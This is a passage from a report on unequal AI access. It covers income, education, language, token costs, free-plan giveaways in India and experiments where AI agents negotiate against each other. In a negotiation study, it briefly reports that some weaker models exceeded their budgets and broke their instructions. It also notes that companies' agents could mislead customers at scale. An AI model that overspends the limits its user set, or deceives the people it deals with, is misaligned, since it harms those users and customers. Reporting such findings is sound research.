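Among poorer countries, the link between income and AI use is clearer. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that the gap with richer countries widens sharply where GDP per head is below $20,000, and that less than 10% of working-age people use AI in some of the least developed countries of Africa and Asia. Strauss likewise found that income was most strongly linked to Claude use in the low-income group. Many people in these countries also have no phone of their own. But Malawi and Laos had lower use than their income and internet access would predict, and Microsoft points to their languages, which have little text for training AI.

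### Why the gap is larger for Claude

People in the North are less than twice as likely as people in the South to use AI, while Singapore's Claude index is 23 times Nigeria's. The second gap is larger partly because it compares two countries near opposite ends of the scale, while the first compares two broad averages. Claude also attracts better-off users, as the American survey data showed, and its users do a lot of programming. Claude use may therefore follow income more closely than AI use in general does.

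The two companies also measure different things. Microsoft counts people, while Anthropic counts conversations, which depend on how much each person uses Claude as well:

use per person in the population = share of people who use AI × use per user

Suppose 30% of people in a rich country use a chatbot and average 20 conversations a week, while 15% of people in a poor country use it and average 8. The rich country has twice the share of users but five times as many conversations per person (6 a week against 1.2). Differences in how much each user uses the chatbot could thus make the gap in conversations per person much larger than the gap in the share of users. Limits on free use and subscription prices would also have the most effect on how much each user uses it.

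OpenAI has tried to measure depth of use more directly by counting reasoning tokens, as part of its work on the "capability overhang", its term for the gap between what AI can do and what people use it for. It reports that some countries use three times as many of these tokens per person as others, and that income alone does not explain the difference.

How far this counts against the importance of purchasing power depends on whose tokens are averaged. Every paying subscriber in two countries might use 30,000 reasoning tokens a week, while 50 people in every thousand subscribe in the richer country and only one in the poorer. An average over subscribers would show no difference between the countries, because it leaves out people who can't afford a subscription. An average over the whole population, with everyone who doesn't subscribe counted as zero, would show a fiftyfold difference. If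 OpenAI's comparison covers only subscribers, income would unsurprisingly explain little of the difference between countries, because everyone included can already pay. An average over all ChatGPT users would be more informative, but it would still leave out people who cannot get online.

### What people in poorer countries use AI for

People in poorer countries use Claude less, but their conversations tend to be at least as demanding. Anthropic found that people in countries with lower use brought Claude longer tasks, judged by the time a person would need without AI, and left more decisions to it. Programming was the most common use in every country in the August 2025 data, but it tended to take up a larger share in poorer countries, while use in richer ones was spread over more kinds of work.

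Anthropic's explanation is that early adopters of a technology usually have a specific, valuable use for it, and casual users come later. In a country where few people use Claude, most users may be programmers or students, while in Denmark more of them have casual uses such as planning dinner. If so, the demanding conversations in poorer countries reflect how few people there use Claude, and are weak evidence of what the average resident would gain from it.

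How people use Claude also varies with a country's income. Coursework makes up a larger share of use in poorer countries, and is highest in Indonesia, while work and personal use make up larger shares in richer ones. Anthropic suggests that one possible reason is that people in poorer countries are less able to pay, and homework may be easier to do on a free plan than software engineering.

Daepp and Slaughter found that even on Microsoft's free Bing Copilot, a larger share of conversations was about schooling in poorer countries and about leisure in richer ones. Subscription prices therefore can't be the only reason for the difference. Poorer countries tend to have younger populations, and their few AI users may include many students. Anthropic notes that people in richer countries may also have more free time and an internet connection they don't have to ration.

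The two studies disagree about work. Daepp and Slaughter found that paid work and job-seeking tended to take a larger share in poorer countries, whereas Anthropic found that work took a larger share in richer ones. The studies examined different products more than a year apart and sorted conversations differently. Anthropic used only three categories, so a very large share for coursework leaves less for work. The pattern for schooling and leisure appears in both studies, so it is safer to rely on.

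What users get from Claude may also depend on how they write to it. Anthropic estimated the years of schooling needed to understand users' prompts and Claude's answers, and found that the two were strongly correlated across 117 countries (0.925). Anthropic takes this as a sign that skill in writing prompts affects how well Claude works. But the task can determine how hard both the prompt and the answer are to read, as with a question about a chemistry thesis. Since a simple question often deserves a simple reply, the correlation does not show that people who write plainly get worse help.

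For its June report, Anthropic (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to records of how they used Claude. Users outside high-income countries estimated that AI could do a larger share of their tasks entirely on its own, by about 10 percentage points, than users in high-income countries did. AI may be able to replace more of what workers do in poorer countries, which could make it especially useful to small businesses there but also a particular threat to their clerks' jobs. Respondents in lower-income countries were also more worried about job losses. But the survey left out infrequent users, and about 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, so it is weak evidence about workers in general.

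Language makes early users in poorer countries even less typical of the population. Daepp and Slaughter found that people relied heavily on English, even where it is not the main language. Fluent English often comes from expensive schooling, so a free chatbot in a poor country may reach the richest people there first.

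## How much of the gap is due to money

Richer people and richer countries use more AI, but this does not show that price stops others from using it. Income is correlated with schooling, occupation, age and language, each of which affects how useful a chatbot is to someone. Suppose 60% of graduates and 20% of everyone else use a chatbot, regardless of income. If graduates make up 70% of a rich neighbourhood and 20% of a poor one, usage will be 48% in the rich neighbourhood and 28% in the poor one, a 20-point gap even though income has no effect on anyone's use.

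Money can also matter in two ways that need different remedies. Some people can't pay for a phone or a plan today, and a lower price would help them at once. A subscription discount does little for others, who grew up in families that couldn't pay for much schooling and so never learned fluent English or got the kind of office job where people use chatbots.

Three tests can help separate the effect of today's prices from everything else that goes with income.

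1. Free products: if richer or better-educated people also use free AI more, subscription prices can't be the whole reason.
2. Like with like: if people with the same occupation or schooling use AI about equally, whatever their income, then jobs or schooling probably explain most of the income gap.
3. Price cuts: if price keeps people out, many more should use AI when it becomes cheaper.

Each test has a weakness. People still need a phone and data to use a free chatbot, and both cost money. Comparing people with the same degree hides the effect of the money that paid for the degree. Companies advertise their price cuts, so use may rise because of the advertising rather than the lower price.

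### Gaps in products that cost nothing

Most of ChatGPT's users pay nothing for it, according to OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT*. Differences in who uses it at all are therefore mostly differences in who uses the free version.

In Europe, those differences are large. In 2025, 49.0% of people in the European Union with a higher education had used generative AI in the previous three months. The share was 25.7% among people with a medium level of education and 22.3% among those with at most a lower secondary education, according to Watanabe's analysis of figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. Asking a free chatbot a single question counted as use, so the price of a subscription can't explain the gap of 26.7 points between the top and bottom groups.

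The middle group is only 3.4 points above the bottom one, although people who finish secondary school usually earn more than those who don't. Students make this comparison less clear because Eurostat classifies them by the schooling they have completed so far. In Latvia, 42.4% of people with low education used generative AI, compared with 33.4% of the whole population.

Across 15 European countries with usable data, the median share of students who had used generative AI was 85.5%. Few students have much income of their own, but they have essays to write and exams to pass. Where most people already have a phone and a connection, having a reason to use AI seems to matter more than being able to pay for it.

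American surveys and browsing records also found that richer households were more likely to use most of the chatbots with free plans.

### AI and the early internet

Going online in the early 2000s usually meant paying for a computer and a monthly connection, but a European already online in 2025 could use a chatbot for free. If cost explained much of the education gap in internet use, the gap in AI use should be smaller at the same overall level of use.

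Watanabe's comparison of 16 European countries fits this prediction. The median education gap, in percentage points, was about half as large for generative AI as for the internet. Watanabe matched each country's AI use in 2025 to an earlier year of internet use, and accepted the match only if the two rates were within five points of each other. In Spain, 37.9% of people used generative AI in 2025, and the closest match was 2003, when 36.6% used the internet.

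| Spain | Low education | High education | Point gap | Ratio gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet, 2003 | 14.9% | 71.2% | 56.3 | 4.8 |
| Generative AI, 2025 | 20.2% | 50.6% | 30.4 | 2.5 |

Thirteen EU countries had no matching year. In twelve of them, including Germany, France, Italy and Poland, internet use was already too high to match in the first year with complete data. Ireland had years with internet use above and below its AI rate, but none close enough to match. The result therefore leaves out most of the EU's largest economies.

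Students do not explain why the point gap is smaller for AI. When Watanabe compared only people aged 25 to 54 for both technologies, the AI gap was still smaller in all 12 matched countries, by a median of 21.7 points. Changes in the population's schooling may explain much more of the difference, since adjusting for them shrinks it considerably.

The ratio gap is less reliable because it depends on very small numbers. In Romania in 2006, 65.8% of people with high education used the internet, compared with 1.7% of those with low education, a ratio of 39. If the true figure for low education had been 2.7%, the ratio would have been 24. The ratio was smaller for AI in 13 of the 16 countries. But when Watanabe accepted only matches within 2.5 points, it was smaller for AI in 7 of 10 countries, which could easily happen by chance.

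Internet banking can help test whether price explains the gap because, like AI, it costs little or nothing extra for people who are already online. At a similar level of use, its education gap was about the same as the internet's in percentage points, and the ratio between education groups was larger than the internet's in 12 of 15 countries. Low cost was evidently not enough to make internet banking spread evenly. AI may have spread more evenly for other reasons, such as being easy to use in ordinary language, so Watanabe's result is only weak evidence that cost caused the internet's larger gap.

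### People with similar schooling

An Italian survey allows a comparison between people of different means but similar age, gender and schooling. Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, questioned 1,906 Italian-speaking adults between May and August 2025. They report an odds ratio of 1.73 for people with higher incomes compared with those with lower ones. The odds of using AI are the share of people who use it divided by the share who don't, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's:

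odds ratio = (users ÷ non-users in group A) ÷ (users ÷ non-users in group B)

In the survey, 86% of the higher group and 78% of the lower group used chatbots, a gap of about 8 points. The odds ratio of 1.73 compares the two groups' odds of using AI, so it does not mean that 73% more people use it. The middle group's rate was almost the same as the lower group's.

The gap did not shrink when Savoldi and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, region and education. It barely changed, at 1.71, when they added people's experience with older language tools such as machine translation and voice assistants. Something associated with income therefore seems to matter beyond schooling and familiarity with technology. However, the estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range of about 1.2 to 2.6.

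The survey also asked people to place themselves in a socioeconomic bracket rather than report their income, and a teacher and a plumber with the same salary might choose different brackets. Participants volunteered online, so people who could not afford internet access were unlikely to take part. Graduates made up 69% of the sample, compared with about 15% of Italian adults.

The non-users' reasons have little to do with price. Of the 373 non-users, about 40% didn't know about chatbots or how to use them, and the rest preferred not to use them or saw no use for them. Among those who lacked knowledge or skills, 70% wanted help understanding and using chatbots.

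### People with the same job

Denmark has better data on income. For *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) worked with the national statistics office to survey about 18,000 people in 11 occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers, between November 2023 and January 2024. They linked the answers to official records of each person's earnings and wealth in 2022.

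ChatGPT use at work varied widely by occupation. About 65% of marketing professionals had used it for work, compared with 12% of financial advisers, even though financial advisers are not much poorer. Differences in earnings within an occupation mattered much less. The table converts Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates into the difference in use associated with earning twice as much.

| Comparison between workers | Extra use at twice the earnings |
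|---|---|
| Same occupation | 1.5 points |
| Also allowing for age, experience, gender and wealth | 5.7 points |
| Also in the same workplace, with similar tasks | 3.3 points |

The effect grows in the second row because older workers tend to earn more and use ChatGPT less, which hides part of the link between earnings and use. So a simple correlation can understate the effect of income as well as overstate it.

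Even the largest of these effects is modest. Humlum and Vestergaard's estimate implies that earnings would have to be about 3.4 times as high to raise use by 10 percentage points. They write that it would take a 122% increase, but they read a change in log earnings as a percentage change. By comparison, women were 14 percentage points less likely than men to have used ChatGPT for work, after the same adjustments for age, experience, earnings and wealth.

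Wealth is a more direct test of whether a lack of money limited workers' use of ChatGPT. If it did, workers with more savings should use ChatGPT more than others with the same earnings. After the adjustments, wealth had almost no relationship with use. This result is not conclusive, because most people can't easily spend the value of their home or pension, but it fits Humlum and Vestergaard's view that higher earners use ChatGPT more because they are more able workers.

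Few of the workers were paying for ChatGPT. In the two weeks before the survey, 34% had used it, while 7% had an active Plus subscription.

Humlum and Vestergaard also asked workers why they did not plan to use ChatGPT for tasks where they thought it could halve the time needed. Among these workers, 42% said they needed training and 36% said their employer restricted its use. In an experiment, the researchers told randomly chosen workers how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save them. These workers raised their own estimates of the time saved, but their use of ChatGPT did not increase over the next two weeks.

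However, a $20 AI plan costs a typical Danish worker a tiny share of their pay. The Danish results therefore show that higher earnings can be associated with more AI use even where affordability is a minor problem, but they don't show how many Nigerian accountants would use AI more if it were cheaper.

### When the employer pays

When an employer provides a chatbot, the worker pays nothing for it. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in the same 11 occupations and asked what their employers had done about AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports the results, comparing workers of similar age, gender and experience in the same occupation.

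| What the employer did | Workers who had used a chatbot at work |
|---|---|
| None of these | 41% |
| Provided a chatbot | 57% |
| Provided training | 69% |
| Encouraged use | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

Providing a chatbot was associated with 16 percentage points more use, while encouragement, which costs almost nothing, was associated with 35 points more. Daily use was 7% where employers did nothing and 28% where they did all three. Many workers probably need permission more than a subscription, especially when they can already use a free chatbot but aren't sure whether their manager would approve.

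The comparison may exaggerate what employers can achieve, since a manager is more likely to encourage AI where staff already like it. Firms' age, size and productivity explain little about which firms encourage it, but those records don't measure staff enthusiasm. Humlum and Vestergaard also cite a study in which researchers offered Microsoft Copilot to randomly chosen workers. The share who accepted depended heavily on the firm, although the offer was the same.

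### What happened when paid plans became free in India

India has had the largest price cuts. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go there in August 2025 at 399 rupees a month, less than $5, or about 2% of average income. It then made the plan free for a year for anyone who signed up from 4 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users*, 2025). Google and the AI search company Perplexity gave away more expensive plans through mobile operators.

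By mid-December, 73 million people in India used ChatGPT each day, 607% more than a year earlier, according to Sensor Tower app-tracking data in The Star's *With freebies, OpenAI, Google vie for Indian users and training data* (2025). That increase covers twelve months, but the offer of a free year of ChatGPT Go had started only six weeks before. Growth in downloads of generative AI apps in India peaked in September and October, before the offer began, according to other Sensor Tower data reported by AIChief. Much of the increase in use therefore came before the offer, and some of it came even before the cheap plan went on sale.

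The free year had a clearer effect on payments. ChatGPT's in-app purchase revenue in India fell 33% in November and another 32% in December, to 54% below its October level. People who might have paid for Go could now get it for free, so some of the benefit went to people who could already afford the plan.

Free offers can also miss people with little money. According to BestMediaInfo's *Why Perplexity, Gemini and ChatGPT are free in India*, customers of the mobile operator Jio needed an eligible unlimited 5G plan to get 18 free months of Google's AI Pro. Someone with a cheap 4G phone could not qualify. Gemini's daily users in India rose by only 15% in the first weeks of that offer, to 17 million.

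Between July 2025 and January 2026, all 360 million customers of another operator, Airtel, could claim a free year of Perplexity's $200-a-year Pro plan. CFi.CN's *Perplexity印度免费AI一年后收入不降反升60%* (2026) reports that Perplexity's monthly users in India rose from about 2.6 million to a peak of 22 million. New downloads fell by more than 90% after the offer closed, but the app still had about 14 million monthly users in July 2026.

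The eightfold rise was a strong response to the giveaway, but even if all 22 million users were Airtel customers, they made up only 6% of those eligible for the free plan. Some of the others had phones that couldn't run the app, had never heard of the offer or were happy with ChatGPT. The $200 price can't have been the only obstacle for most of the people who didn't use the app, since removing it didn't make them users.

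The price also can't fully explain why the 22 million joined Perplexity. It already had a free version, so anybody who was online could have used it before. In its promotion, Airtel told millions of people about the app and gave them a better version. Some may have moved from another chatbot, which would raise Perplexity's use without raising AI use overall.

### Did people stay when the free year ended?

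Perplexity had 14 million users in July 2026, but most people with a free plan still had it, so the figure does not show that people will stay when they have to pay. Only those who had claimed the one-year plan in the second half of July 2025 had reached the end of it, and nearly nine tenths of the app's downloads during the offer came after July 2025.

Perplexity's Indian revenue from subscriptions and in-app purchases rose by about 60% after its free Pro offer closed. Begeek's *En Inde, le pari fou de Perplexity commence enfin à payer* (2026) describes the giveaway as a mad bet that is starting to pay off. Another explanation is that new customers who wanted Pro now had to buy it, which would raise revenue even if nobody renewed.

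Some people may also be paying by accident. Perplexity began asking for a payment card after the offer started, a change that Business Today (2026) described as a test of customers' trust. CFi.CN notes that the revenue figures don't distinguish people who chose to pay from those who forgot to cancel. Accidental charges matter most for poor customers, who may notice them only after losing money they needed for something else.

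The ChatGPT Go offer will be a larger test. The earliest free years ended in November 2026, after which the plan renews at 399 rupees a month unless the user cancels, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026). OpenAI has offered some customers who tried to cancel three months at 99 rupees a month. *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the offer may appear after a user gives price as the reason and names Gemini as the alternative. OpenAI evidently expects some of these customers to stay at a quarter of the price. Others will learn to cite price to get the discount, whether or not they can afford the full plan.

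Indians spend very little on AI apps relative to how much they use them. India had about 19% of the users of leading AI assistant apps in 2025, ahead of the United States with 10%, according to PoweredByAI's *India’s AI boom pushes firms to trade near-term revenue for users*. It accounts for about 20% of generative AI app downloads but only 1% of in-app purchases, so Indians spend about one twenty-fifth as much per download as people elsewhere. Lower prices and free offers explain part of this, and the figures leave out subscriptions bought on a website. Still, low incomes seem to limit the use of paid AI in India far more than the use of free chatbots.

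### Language as a barrier to good answers

A free chatbot is less useful to someone whose language it handles badly. Daepp and Slaughter compared the languages people used in Bing Copilot in 2024 with how well 15 AI models scored on the same questions in each language.

| Main region of the languages | Languages tested | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Americas and Europe | 12 | 64.6% |
| Asia and Oceania | 12 | 58.1% |
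| Africa | 5 | 41.3% |

Languages with scores below about 65% were generally used less than a hundredth as much as English, including some with very many speakers. Above that level, use tended to rise with the score. African languages were almost absent. In many Asian and African countries, the share of Copilot users who mainly wrote in English was larger than the share of the population who could speak it.

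Poor answers probably lead some people to switch to English and others to give up. But the countries where people speak these languages also tend to be poor, so the pattern could partly reflect who owned a phone. Daepp and Slaughter cite research that tried to allow for this and found that, in countries where the main language has little text online, AI adoption was 20% lower than expected from their incomes, populations and internet access. Language therefore seems to matter in addition to money, at least for the models of that period, though models have since improved in many languages.

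A Kenyan student who writes fluent English gets better answers from a free chatbot than a farmer who speaks only Luo, even if they use the same app on the same kind of phone. A cheaper subscription would not close that gap, but a model that worked better in Luo could.

### Why some languages cost more

Language also affects the price of metered AI, because some languages need more tokens to express the same thing. A program called a tokeniser splits text into tokens, giving common strings of letters their own token and breaking rare ones into several. Developers usually build tokenisers from text that contains a lot of English, so a common English word is often a single token, while a word in Amharic or Burmese may need several.

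The way computers store text can make this worse. An English letter takes one byte, and an Amharic or Hindi character usually takes three. Many tokenisers start with single bytes and join those that often appear together. If a tokeniser has no joins for a script, one character can become three tokens. Newer tokenisers have larger vocabularies that cover more languages, which reduces the difference but does not always remove it.

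For a user who pays by the token, the calculation is:

cost in another language = cost in English × (tokens needed in that language ÷ tokens needed in English)

Suppose a language needs three times as many tokens as English. The short question and answer that cost 2.8 cents in English with Claude Fable 5.2 would cost 8.4 cents, and $20 would buy about 240 of them instead of 700. Someone in a poor country who speaks that language could pay three times as much as an English speaker and would probably get a worse answer.

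The extra cost is smaller for hard questions if the model reasons in English. With 20,000 reasoning tokens, the same question would cost 88 cents instead of 83, because only the question and the final answer take extra tokens.

Free users don't pay for the extra tokens directly, but they can still notice the effects. A reply that needs three times as many tokens takes three times as long to finish at the same speed, and a long document uses up more of the model's limit on how much text it can handle at once. Serving these users also costs the company more, which gives it a reason to set tighter usage limits where people are least likely to subscribe.

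### Where price limits access most

Price limits access most for people who can't afford a phone. Free chatbot plans don't help them, and surveys of people who are already online leave them out. Once people have a phone and some data, price has much less effect on whether they ever open a chatbot. European students use AI heavily despite small incomes, Danish workers respond more to encouragement than to a free licence, and Italian non-users mostly lack knowledge or interest.

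Price matters even more for paid plans in poorer countries, as India's low spending suggests. It is still uncertain how much use of paid plans would rise there if people could afford them, because the free offers combined a lower price with heavy promotion and most of the results cover people who had not yet been billed.

Lack of money probably limits the use of agents and other computation-heavy tools the most, because few people in poor countries could afford a $200 monthly plan. The Indian giveaways covered much cheaper plans, so a better test would give people in poor countries several months of a $200 plan, with training, and compare what they did with what a similar group did on free plans.

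## What happens when one person's AI is weaker than another's

A weaker AI can put its user at an absolute disadvantage, meaning that it helps less than a better one would, whatever other people use. When the AI is a shopping agent, this can cost the user money. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports that nine AI models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of 6,156 Christmas shopping runs, and that only Claude Opus never did. In a test by the payment company Visa, shopping agents failed nearly half the time, and some scored higher than others (Roberts, 2026, *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*).

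A weaker AI puts its user at a competitive disadvantage when people's AIs work against each other. If two AI agents negotiate the sale of a car, every dollar the buyer's agent takes off the price is a dollar the seller loses. This weakens the argument that free AI is good enough. A free chatbot that explains a hospital letter well is just as useful if richer patients have a better one, but a free agent that bargains twice as well as last year's can still lose to a paid agent that has improved even more.

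Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, argue that this kind of competition sets agents apart from earlier technologies. Agents can bargain and bid on their users' behalf, and someone who can afford many agents can have them all work on a problem at once. Their argument is about what could happen, but experiments have tested part of it.

### Project Deal

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office let Claude buy and sell personal belongings for them for one week in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices and in what style. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for that person's agent. It gave everyone a $100 budget, which it paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for their purchases and sales. The agents then posted listings,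 haggled and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without consulting the employees.

Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel with the same people. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants did not know the models differed. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants later met to exchange the goods.

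Participants were randomly assigned Haiku or Opus, so the results can't be explained by Opus users owning better things or being more eager to trade. The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku.

| Outcome | Difference with Opus | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 more | Yes |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 less | Yes |
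| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | Yes |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | No |
| Satisfaction with deals, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher | No |

The average price was $20.05, so the price differences were about 13% for sellers and 12% for buyers. In the real market, the average participant made 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases. Someone who traded that much with Haiku would have ended the week about $14 worse off than with Opus. Anthropic notes that these estimates could be too high if Opus agents were also better at finding good opportunities.

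Opus agents may also have taken some of their extra deals from other people. Once an Opus agent has bought a lamp, no Haiku agent can buy it. So giving everyone Opus might not give everyone two more deals.

### One bicycle at two prices

One participant was selling a broken folding bicycle, about ten years old. With Opus on both sides, the seller's agent suggested $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65. When a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer, it got only $38, a loss of $27 for the seller and an equal gain for the buyer.

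The price decides how the two people divide the gains from trade:

gains from trade = most the buyer would pay − least the seller would accept

Suppose the buyer would have paid up to $80 and the seller would have accepted $30. The gains from trade are then $50 at either price.

| Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | $35 | $15 |
| $38 | $8 | $42 |

Under these assumptions, the seller is still $8 better off selling through Haiku than not selling at all. A weak agent can therefore be worth using even if its owner gets only a small share of the gains.

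The bicycle is an extreme example, since $27 is ten times the average difference for sellers. Anthropic also reports an average price of $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, and $18.63 when both agents were Opus. That $5.55 difference is easy to misread. It is more than twice what using Haiku was estimated to cost a buyer, probably because the two averages cover different items.

### Why people did not notice

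Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 as the midpoint. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Anthropic also asked participants to rank their results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results.

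A poor bargain is hard to recognise because nothing visibly goes wrong. A chatbot's wrong answer may come to light later, but $38 looks like a reasonable price for a broken bicycle if you don't know that another agent would have got $65. Participants saw their results from all four markets before answering the survey, which should have helped, but they were judging whole sets of trades, in which getting something they wanted could easily outweigh a few dollars. Even in the real, all-Opus market, one agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had.

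Outside an experiment, people see only one price, with no second price to compare it with, and may never learn which model the other side used. Someone who doesn't notice a loss has no reason to complain, switch to another agent or pay for a better one.

However, the survey is weaker evidence than the prices. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so the survey could have missed a moderate preference. The fairness scale had opposite kinds of unfairness at its two ends, so deals unfair in opposite directions could have averaged out to about 4.

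Project Deal's participants were volunteers from a single AI company, trading with colleagues for small sums. One asked for an agent that would seem nice and not like a haggler. Strangers bargaining over a month's rent might push harder and check the result more carefully. Anthropic sells both models, so it gains if customers think the stronger one is worth paying for. Newer models have since replaced both, and the gap between today's versions could be larger or smaller.

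### Do other experiments agree?

An earlier simulation also supports this. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents bargain over real products, including electronics, vehicles and property, for imaginary buyers and sellers. Both sides first used the same strong model, DeepSeek-R1. Replacing the seller's agent with a weaker one lowered the average price by 7–14%, while replacing the buyer's agent raised it by only 1–2%.

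Zhu and colleagues call the sellers' loss a loss of profit, but their figures measure the fall in price, and profit would fall by a larger percentage. If a seller pays $80 for something that would have sold for $100, a 14% lower price cuts the profit from $20 to $6. For buyers, even 2% matters on a large purchase. The simulations included property, so the average payment was about $1.4 million, and 2% of that was nearly $30,000.

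Some weak agents also broke their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, exceeded its budget in about 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Some buyers' agents revealed a generous budget and then paid more than the list price. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers, would not trust an AI to negotiate a car purchase. The weakest models in the study were already old in 2025, so these failures should be less common now.

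In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 supply-contract negotiations between newer models. They paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini, with each model playing both buyer and seller. The table shows the buyer's share of the gains from trade.

| Buyer's agent | Seller uses GPT-5-mini | Seller uses GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.3% | 37.9% |

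If both sides start with GPT-5-mini and only the buyer upgrades, the buyer's share rises by about 10 percentage points. If the seller then upgrades too, the buyer's share falls to 37.9%, slightly below where it began. In a market like this, people could pay for better AI mainly to avoid falling behind. The seller's choice of model mattered more than the buyer's, as Zhu and colleagues also found. In Project Deal, the two effects were about equal.

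When models from different companies negotiated, the more capable one did not always get the larger share of the gains. Alibaba's top model, Qwen3-Max, was one of the most capable in the study but kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to the top models from OpenAI and Google. Giving GPT-5.2 more reasoning effort shortened negotiations but did not significantly change how the two sides divided the gains, so paying for more computation on the same model may bring little advantage in bargaining.

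The weakest models also did badly when negotiating with copies of themselves. Models in the lowest of three capability groups agreed to a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, compared with 0.6% in the middle group and none in the top group. Nearly all of these mistakes came from two older models that do not reason before answering. A cheap current model that does reason might avoid most of them.

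### Does the model matter more than its instructions?

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for agents that negotiated over a used Toyota. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so the agents were negotiating how to split the $4,000 difference. Results depended heavily on who had written the instructions. A slide about using better models reads "not much of a difference".

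This conflicts with Project Deal, where the model mattered but telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on its prices or its chance of selling. Differences in participants' skill may have had more chance to show in the study by Imas and colleagues because it paid people more if their agents did better and let them test their instructions as often as they liked. Project Deal's participants had one short interview, and at least one used it to ask for an agent that talked like a sad cowboy.

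Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and suggest it could become a new source of inequality. A skilled user with a cheap model might then do better than a careless user with an expensive one. Money would still matter if people learn this skill mostly by using agents they have to pay for.

Opening offers may explain part of why some AI agents negotiate better than others. In Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, agents that knew what the other side wanted did not reliably get better deals, and opening offers largely determined the outcome. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that the better-informed side got less of the gains in all five models tested. In Project Deal, an Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers bid. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby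 and got $35.

An agent can open with a firm price without being hostile. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) links ambitious first offers and patience to better terms and more completed deals. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh describes a tournament where warm agents tended to do better and aggressive ones more often failed to reach a deal. An owner who simply tells an agent to be tough could therefore make it hostile without making it bargain ambitiously or patiently.

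Speed can matter too. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a market simulated by Microsoft, customers' agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, so a quick reply was 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. A business that paid for faster AI could therefore take customers from a slower rival with a better offer.

People can also waste a good agent's advice. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment with 243 people, the AI's proposals created more value than the participants' own. But when the AI only gave advice, people often changed or ignored it, and much of the benefit disappeared. Differences between models may therefore matter most when people let agents act alone, as they did in Project Deal.

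### Where else unequal AI could matter

Most shops charge everyone the same listed price, which protects customers with weak agents because there is nothing to negotiate. Bargaining by AI is more common between businesses. Walmart already uses an automated system to negotiate with suppliers its staff could not deal with individually, according to *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). AI may bargain for consumers next. Colliander reports in *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026) that Anthropic has consulted law firms about how agents should represent people in negotiations, which could include disputes with customer service and talks about pay.

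A job applicant with a weaker model could also lose to someone with a better one, though the bargaining experiments did not test this. If 100 people apply for one job, 99 will be turned down even if AI improves every application. But employers may pay less attention to polished letters once everybody can produce them, and no model can give applicants work experience they lack. AI can also help one applicant without hurting others, for example by finding a suitable vacancy that few people have noticed.

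Even before AI, a tenant trying to recover a deposit from a large landlord faced someone with more money and experience. A free chatbot that finds the relevant law and drafts a letter could narrow that gap, even if the landlord has a better model. But the gap could widen again if the landlord uses agents to contest every claim, including small ones that were once not worth a lawyer's time. Sharp and colleagues write that companies' agents could mislead customers on a much larger scale, but also that customers' agents could compare prices and flag deceptive offers.

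There is some evidence that AI is already affecting legal disputes, but it does not compare strong tools with weak ones. In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, lawyers said that clients' use of AI had made cases harder to settle by giving clients unrealistic expectations and introducing inaccurate or irrelevant case law. A client who turns down a good settlement because of bad AI advice is harmed whatever AI the other side has.

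*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) leaves open whether inequality between agents would be worse than the inequality people already face. It discusses two proposed remedies: giving everyone a basic agent, and certifying agents so that people can choose to deal only with agents of similar ability. Certification could work in a market like Project Deal's, where a seller can choose among many buyers, but it would do little for someone disputing a bill with their only electricity supplier.

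## How gaps could grow or shrink over time

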